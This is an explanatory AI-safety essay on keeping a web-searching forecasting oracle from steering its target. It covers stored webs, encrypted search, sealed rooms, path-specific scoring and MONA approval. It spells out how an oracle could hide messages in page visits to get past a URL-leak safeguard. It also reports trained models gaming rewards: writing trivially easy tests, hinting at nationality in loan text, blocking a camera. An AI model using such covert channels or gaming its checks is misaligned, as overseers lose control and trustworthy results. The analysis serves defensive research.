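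The designers would also need separate software, which the oracle couldn't tamper with, to draw the random numbers and encrypt the queries. Tiptoe protects people who want to keep their queries secret, but an oracle might gain by revealing its own. In the two-server example, an oracle that chose the "random" sets itself could use them to spell out a message. It could do the same with the random numbers used in encryption.

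Tiptoe returns the addresses of pages, and visiting them in the ordinary way reveals which ones the oracle chose, so the oracle would also need a private way to read them. In *Lightweb*, Dauterman and Corrigan-Gibbs (2023) propose a system for browsing text-based pages without revealing which pages the user reads, even to the servers that host them.

An oracle's operators may not need any of this, because they could store the search index themselves. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that Tiptoe's index for 360 million pages would take up at least 48 GiB. Tiptoe would transfer that much data in about 860 searches, or 17 episodes of 50 searches each. Most people would not want to download and update such a large index, but a company that runs an oracle could easily do so. The company would also need copies of the pages themselves, which take up far more space.

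### Visiting only addresses that are already public

Live pages would give the oracle fresher news, but it could put messages in its requests. The designers could try to prevent this with OpenAI's safeguard, which automatically loads an address only if it exactly matches one already found by an independent crawler with no access to anyone's conversations. If there is no match, the safeguard tells the AI system to try another website or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

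OpenAI guarantees only that, with this check, the system won't quietly leak a user's data through the web address itself. It doesn't promise that the pages are trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

For an oracle, the guarantee leaves a lot of room. Choosing one page from a million carries

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits

so 50 visits carry about 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. That is enough for 125 characters of plain text, or about 20 words. A single visit could convey a profit forecast between 0 and 100 million dollars to the nearest thousand, since that takes only about 17 bits.

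To read the message, someone would still need to see the visits and know the code, but a single large site could receive many of the visits. If the oracle made all 50 visits to a site with 1,000 known pages, the site's owner would receive about 500 bits. An accomplice could simplify the code by publishing 26 pages, each with an address ending in a different letter of the alphabet. Once the crawler had recorded them, the oracle could spell out words by visiting the pages in the right order, and every address would pass the check.

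The oracle might not need to send a message, because a visit to a known page can have side effects, such as charging an advertiser. The rule limits what the oracle can write, but the target can still depend on which pages it visits.

Even if the designers cut the list of permitted pages to 1,000, 50 visits would still carry about 500 bits. To stay within the 5 bits that Armstrong and O'Rourke allow in their example of a low-bandwidth oracle, the oracle could make only one visit per episode, to one of 32 pages, which is too little for searching the web. A better solution is for a crawler to fetch every page on the list each day and for the oracle to read the copies. The oracle would again be searching a stored web, and outside servers would receive the same requests whatever it read. At ten pages a second, one crawler could fetch a million pages in about 28 hours, so two crawlers could do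 it every day.

### Which methods keep the target independent of the query?

| Method | What the oracle can find | What outsiders can still see | Is the target independent of the query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored web | Saved pages, some of them old or missing | Nothing, if the logs stay locked and the crawler ignores the oracle's requests | Yes, on those conditions |
| Imitation search engine | Nothing new about the world | Nothing | Yes |
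| Encrypted search, such as Tiptoe | Addresses of relevant pages, with many missed | When and how often it searches, and any ordinary page visits | Only with a fixed schedule, trusted encryption software and private reading |
| Known addresses only | Live pages | Which pages it visits, and when | No |

A stored web is the best choice for most forecasts, because it passes the test and still contains real information. Encrypted search makes more sense if the operators can't keep a large enough index themselves, but it makes it harder to stop the oracle from sending messages.

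None of these methods was meant to support the argument for counterfactual oracles. OpenAI built its products to protect users' data from attackers. A setting that blocks most leaks is useful for that purpose, and OpenAI says it can't guarantee that Lockdown Mode will stop them all. An oracle rewarded for steering would be harder to contain, because it would be rewarded for using any leak that remained. A setting that blocks 99 per cent of possible queries could still fail if query B is among the other 1 per cent.

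### The sealed room

The strictest design lets no information out until the reward is settled. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose putting the AI's computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the AI's text on a screen, types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed, and the episode ends when the operator leaves.

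By the time the operator leaves, the system has already received all its rewards for the episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does afterward, which is too late to change those rewards. A system that cares only about the current episode therefore has no reason to seek power outside, even if it knows exactly how to get it. This argument doesn't depend on erasing answers, but the system could still gain by persuading the operator to give it a higher reward. A counterfactual oracle avoids that danger in erased episodes, where an automatic scorer replaces the human.

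Cohen and colleagues prove a formal version of their claim, that the system probably loses any incentive to seek outside power in the long run, given certain assumptions about how it forms beliefs. Their algorithm could never run on a real computer, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. But the room doesn't depend on the algorithm, so designers could put a different system inside.

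If the room contained a stored copy of the web, the system could search it freely. Forecasts are harder because the operator has to give the reward before leaving the room. For a question about profits in three months, the operator would have to stay in the room for three months, and news of the outcome would have to get in without anything getting out.

A counterfactual oracle could use a similar room without the operator. Engineers can build connections that carry data in only one direction, so the designers could send each day's crawl of the web into the room, and later the outcome, and no query could travel back. In an erased episode, nothing would leave the room before the scorer had recorded the outcome. In the other episodes, only the finished answer would leave, after the oracle had received its reward of zero. The oracle's news would be up to a day old, and it could not ask for a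 page that the crawler had missed.

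## Can the reward be arranged so that the effects of a search do not count?

Designers can let the oracle search the live web and still arrange its reward so that changing the target earns nothing. They can ask only about past events, or score each forecast against what would have happened without the query. They can also have the oracle plan in a model where its queries reach nobody, or reward each query according to an overseer's opinion of it. The second and third methods require a good model of how queries affect the world, which is hard to get. None of the four gives the oracle a reason of its own to avoid accidental damage.

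Most of this work concerns other kinds of AI system, so the applications to a searching oracle are derived here from the published methods.

### Asking only about the past

Suppose the oracle has to predict a company's profit for last year, which the company published after the oracle's training data ends. As with any settled fact, the oracle gains nothing by steering as long as the scorer keeps its own copy of the figure. The designers don't need to erase the answer either, because it can't change the past. They could reward every episode instead of 1 in 100, and score each one immediately instead of after three months.

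To stop the oracle from looking up the answer, designers might use a search engine's date filter, which is supposed to return only pages from before a chosen day. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They searched Google for pages from before each question opened and had a language model check the results for later information. About a third of the 38,879 pages contained some. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page gave a strong hint about the outcome, and for 41 per cent, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81 and 55 per cent.

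One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database from 2017 whose owners kept updating it through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article beside a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Other pages gave false dates for their last update. A timeline of U.S.-Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested the answer to another question.

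These leaks made forecasts much more accurate. On 93 yes-or-no questions with at least one page that gave the answer away, a language model had an average squared error of 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with leak-free documents, and 0.108 with documents that contained the answer or strong hints. A better forecaster might get more out of the leak-free documents, but training on results like these would mostly reinforce searches that find the outcome, which can't be found while a question is still open.

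Even a perfect date filter would let some information through. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. They suspect that today's search engines rank old pages by what has become important since.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. An oracle that gets this question in 2025, with the information that it is already settled, can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found flaws of this kind in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published set and at least 10 per cent in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer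 could already be checked. They also warn that questions written from later news will rarely mention companies that have since closed. Training an oracle on such questions would give it too few examples of profits falling to zero.

The oracle might also remember an outcome from its training data. Developers often check for this by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on events after their training data ended, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Four still showed the pattern that developers take as a sign of memorisation, probably because models legitimately know more about the period close to the end of their data.

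Zhang and Stadie also show why a faint memory matters. Suppose it moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the honest error, so the share of the squared error that disappears is

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

For example, an honest forecast of 60 per cent for an event that happened has a squared error of 0.16. If a vague memory raises the forecast to 80 per cent, halfway to certainty, the squared error falls to 0.04, so the vague memory brings three quarters of the benefit of a perfect one. Designers can estimate the size of this effect by comparing the oracle with a similar model that could not have seen the outcomes.

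### Do habits learned on past questions carry over?

Even if the designers prevent these leaks, the oracle must still search honestly when users ask about the future. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* gives a reason for optimism. Once people use it, a system that learned from labels it could not affect still acts as if its answers did not affect the outcome, even when they do. An oracle trained on past questions might also choose its searches as if they could not affect the target.

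However, high scores on past questions can't confirm this, because a system that seeks information and one that seeks a high score do equally well on them. On an open question, such as the earlier profit example, the system that seeks information would send the informative query, while the one that seeks a high score would send query B, which steadies the profit.

The sealed design avoided this problem because the oracle couldn't tell which episodes counted, but an oracle can easily recognise a question about last year. If only such questions earn rewards, the designers have to hope that it behaves the same way on other questions.

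Forecasting skill may not carry over fully either. Afifi and colleagues made a system's probabilities more reliable by training it on past Polymarket questions, so some skill can be learned this way. But Paleka and colleagues point out that each training question can reveal something about the others. For example, a system that has learned who won an election knows something about who won the primaries. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but the system then reaches each question having already learned about events up to shortly before it. It therefore practises forecasting days ahead, while users may want forecasts for the next three months.

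### Scoring the forecast as if the query had changed nothing

Designers could also keep asking about the future and remove the query's effect from the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and a system could do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Their examples include people's political views and an asset's market price.

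Their method rewards a system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The designers choose a default action and work out what state the delicate part would be in after that action. They then evaluate every other action as if the delicate part were in that same state.

In the simplest test of path-specific objectives, a simulated agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns 10 points but a person is blocking it, and the long path earns 1 point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the designers evaluate each action as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

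For the searching oracle, the delicate part is the target and the default action is to send no query. Let F₀ be the profit the company would have made if the oracle had sent no query, and o(r) the oracle's answer after the real reply r. The score is then

S(F₀, o(r))

The reply still counts, because it informs the answer, but the query's effect on the profit does not. In the profit example, query A raises the expected profit from 10 to 14. The expected scores become:

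| Query | Squared error, usual | Squared error, path-specific | S_g with g(o) = o², usual | S_g with g(o) = o², path-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9 | −9 | 100 | 100 |
| Informative | −4 | −4 | 105 | 105 |
| Steering A | −9 | −9 | 196 | 100 |
| Steering B | −1 | −9 | 100 | 100 |

The informative query is now the best choice under both rules. However, the forecast would describe what would have happened without the oracle's searches, so it would be wrong by however much those searches changed the outcome. If the oracle did send A, for example, its best answer would be 10, even though it expects the company to make 14.

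### Why the score needs a causal model

Once the oracle has sent a query, nobody can observe F₀. Suppose it sends A and the company makes 15. To score the forecast, the designers need to know that the company would have made 11 without A.

The scorer has to know how B changed this particular company's profit, not just B's average effect. B leaves the average profit at 10, so subtracting average effects would change nothing, and B would still score −1. If B makes every deviation from 10 a third as large, a profit of 10.5 means that the company would have made 11.5 without B. But if B replaces the company's uncertain sales with a fixed contract, the scorer can no longer tell from the profit what those sales would have been.

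The scorer also can't draw a plausible value for F₀ at random, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 9. The reply to the informative query contains news about the real company, which wouldn't help the oracle predict a random number. Every query would then score −9, so the oracle would have no reason to search.

The causal model must also be accurate. Suppose it removes 90 per cent of A's effect, so that the profit used for scoring averages 10.4. Under S_g with g(o) = o², A then scores 10.4², or about 108, which is still more than the informative query's 105. The model would have to remove about 94 per cent of the effect for the informative query to score higher.

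Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't measure path-specific effects, so the model can't be built from experiments alone. This is because some variables pass influence along both a path that counts and one that doesn't. A web server can be such a variable, because it sends the reply and may also take the action that changes the profit. Simulations avoid the problem because designers can run the same simulated world twice, with and without the query.

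Everitt and colleagues say causal diagrams have a similar limit, because designers have to know what affects what. They add that this is often easier to know for AI systems, because many of the relationships follow from how the designers built the system. That helps with the link from the answer to the scorer, but the designers didn't build the websites the oracle visits.

Random trials could still reveal large average effects, and designers could forbid the queries that cause them. Small effects would be indistinguishable from noise, as they are in training. If an oracle could foresee an effect that its designers had not measured, it would still have a reason to use that effect.

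### Planning in a world where nobody receives the query

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* addresses the problem by changing how the oracle plans instead of how it is scored. The oracle's only possible action is to display text on a screen, and it plans using a model in which people always see a blank screen.

An oracle that also searches needs a different model. A blank screen hides the answer, but the model would still show outside servers receiving the query, so the oracle would plan to send B. If the designers also blanked the replies, searching would look useless. The model therefore has to leave out the query reaching any outside server but keep the reply the server would have sent. In that model, the oracle can read any page without anyone noticing.

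| What the planning model leaves out | None | Informative | A | B | What the oracle sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reading the answer | −9 | −4 | −9 | −1 | B |
| People reading the answer, servers receiving the query, and the reply | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | Anything or nothing |
| People reading the answer and servers receiving the query | −9 | −4 | −9 | −9 | The informative query |

The scores here are expected squared-error scores in the planning model. If the oracle made several searches, it would start each new plan from the real situation, including anything its earlier queries had changed. It could therefore take those changes into account, but it would never have planned to cause them.

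The oracle has to learn this model from experience, which Holtman points out is difficult even without web search. People in the real world always see an answer, so the oracle's records contain no blank screens. He suggests using occasions when people saw the answer to an unrelated question, because that answer would have been as uninformative about the current question as a blank screen. An oracle that searches the web could similarly learn how a company's profits develop from episodes in which its searches had nothing to do with that company.

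Those records would still lack what the model needs, which is replies obtained without sending a query to an outside server. On the live web, every reply follows a query, so the oracle would have to work out which part of the later outcome the query caused and which would have happened anyway. This is the same causal problem as in path-specific scoring, except that the oracle's learning system has to solve it instead of the designers. A stored web would provide replies without outside queries, but designers who have a good one could let the oracle search it in every episode and would not need the special model.

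If the learned model is wrong, the oracle might base its plan on the mistake. For example, the model might leave out the arrival of the query but still include a pattern from past records that profits were steadier after searches like B. The oracle would then choose B because it looked informative, with no intention of influencing the company, but the effect on the company would be the same.

### Approving each query in advance

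An overseer could avoid the need for a full causal model by judging each query before the oracle sends it. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a training method of this kind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. That estimate doesn't depend on the action's actual consequences.

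For the oracle, the overseer would rate each query on how much it seems likely to reveal about the target. The accuracy of the forecast would train only the answer. Steering normally takes two steps, in which the query changes the profit and the answer then earns the reward. Under MONA, the reward for accuracy doesn't train the query, so it wouldn't reinforce B. The ratings don't depend on the outcome, so the oracle could also receive them in every episode, whether or not a machine erased the answer.

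The researchers tested MONA in three settings, each against ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its programs were better.
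- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.
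- In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An ordinary agent blocked the camera with a box and collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

The loan experiment most resembles a steering query, because an early action changed the reward available to a later one. But all three settings were small, and the two with language models had only two steps, whereas an oracle might send fifty queries before it answers.

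The approval must not depend on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application, and the hidden hints came back. An overseer who rated queries by how accurate forecasts had been after similar queries would also end up rewarding B. A prediction market on the usefulness of each query would have the same problem, because traders who knew about B's effect would bet on it.

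### What approval costs

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. An overseer would probably have rejected the move, which top players first thought was a mistake but which turned out to be brilliant. An oracle might likewise find that some obscure page predicts a company's profits, but training would not reinforce visits to that page unless the overseer could see why they helped. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both because of this lower reward and because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

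Approval also brings back the danger, removed by erasure, that the oracle could influence a reader. No person reads the answer in an erased episode, but an overseer would read the queries and decide their reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. The oracle could gain by making a query sound more useful than it is, especially if it could add an explanation. An overseer who read a query about unpaid suppliers might also act on it before the scorer recorded the profit.

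The designers could reduce both risks by training a program on human ratings and letting it approve the queries. They would probably need one anyway, since a service that answers 100 questions a day with 50 searches each would produce 5,000 daily queries to rate. The oracle could then learn to exploit the program's mistakes, but it would be rewarded for such queries whether or not they changed the company's profit.

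### An indifferent oracle can still do harm

Even if these methods work perfectly, they only make the oracle indifferent to what its queries change. Suppose two queries are equally informative, but one follows a badly built link that deletes a page from the company's website and costs the company 3 million in profit. Under path-specific scoring with squared error, both queries score −4, so the oracle has no reason to prefer the harmless one. If the damaging query were slightly more informative and reduced the variance to 3.9, the oracle would choose it.

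Questions about the past allow the same kind of accident, because a search for last year's profit can still reduce this year's profit. In the planning model, no server receives the request, so the deletion link looks harmless and the oracle misses an effect that a careful system would need to consider. An overseer can do better by rejecting the link, but only if the danger is visible in advance.

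Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling. Most company profits are probably stable, since a few page visits rarely affect them, but a badly built website may not be.

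Their experiments show what happens without stability. When the ice cream agent took a random action 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short path. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the change in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed those interests somewhat.

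Designers could try penalising the oracle for changing the company's profit. If they penalised every change, the oracle would gain by holding the profit steady, which is what query B does. To penalise only the changes the oracle caused, they would need to know what the profit would have been without its queries.
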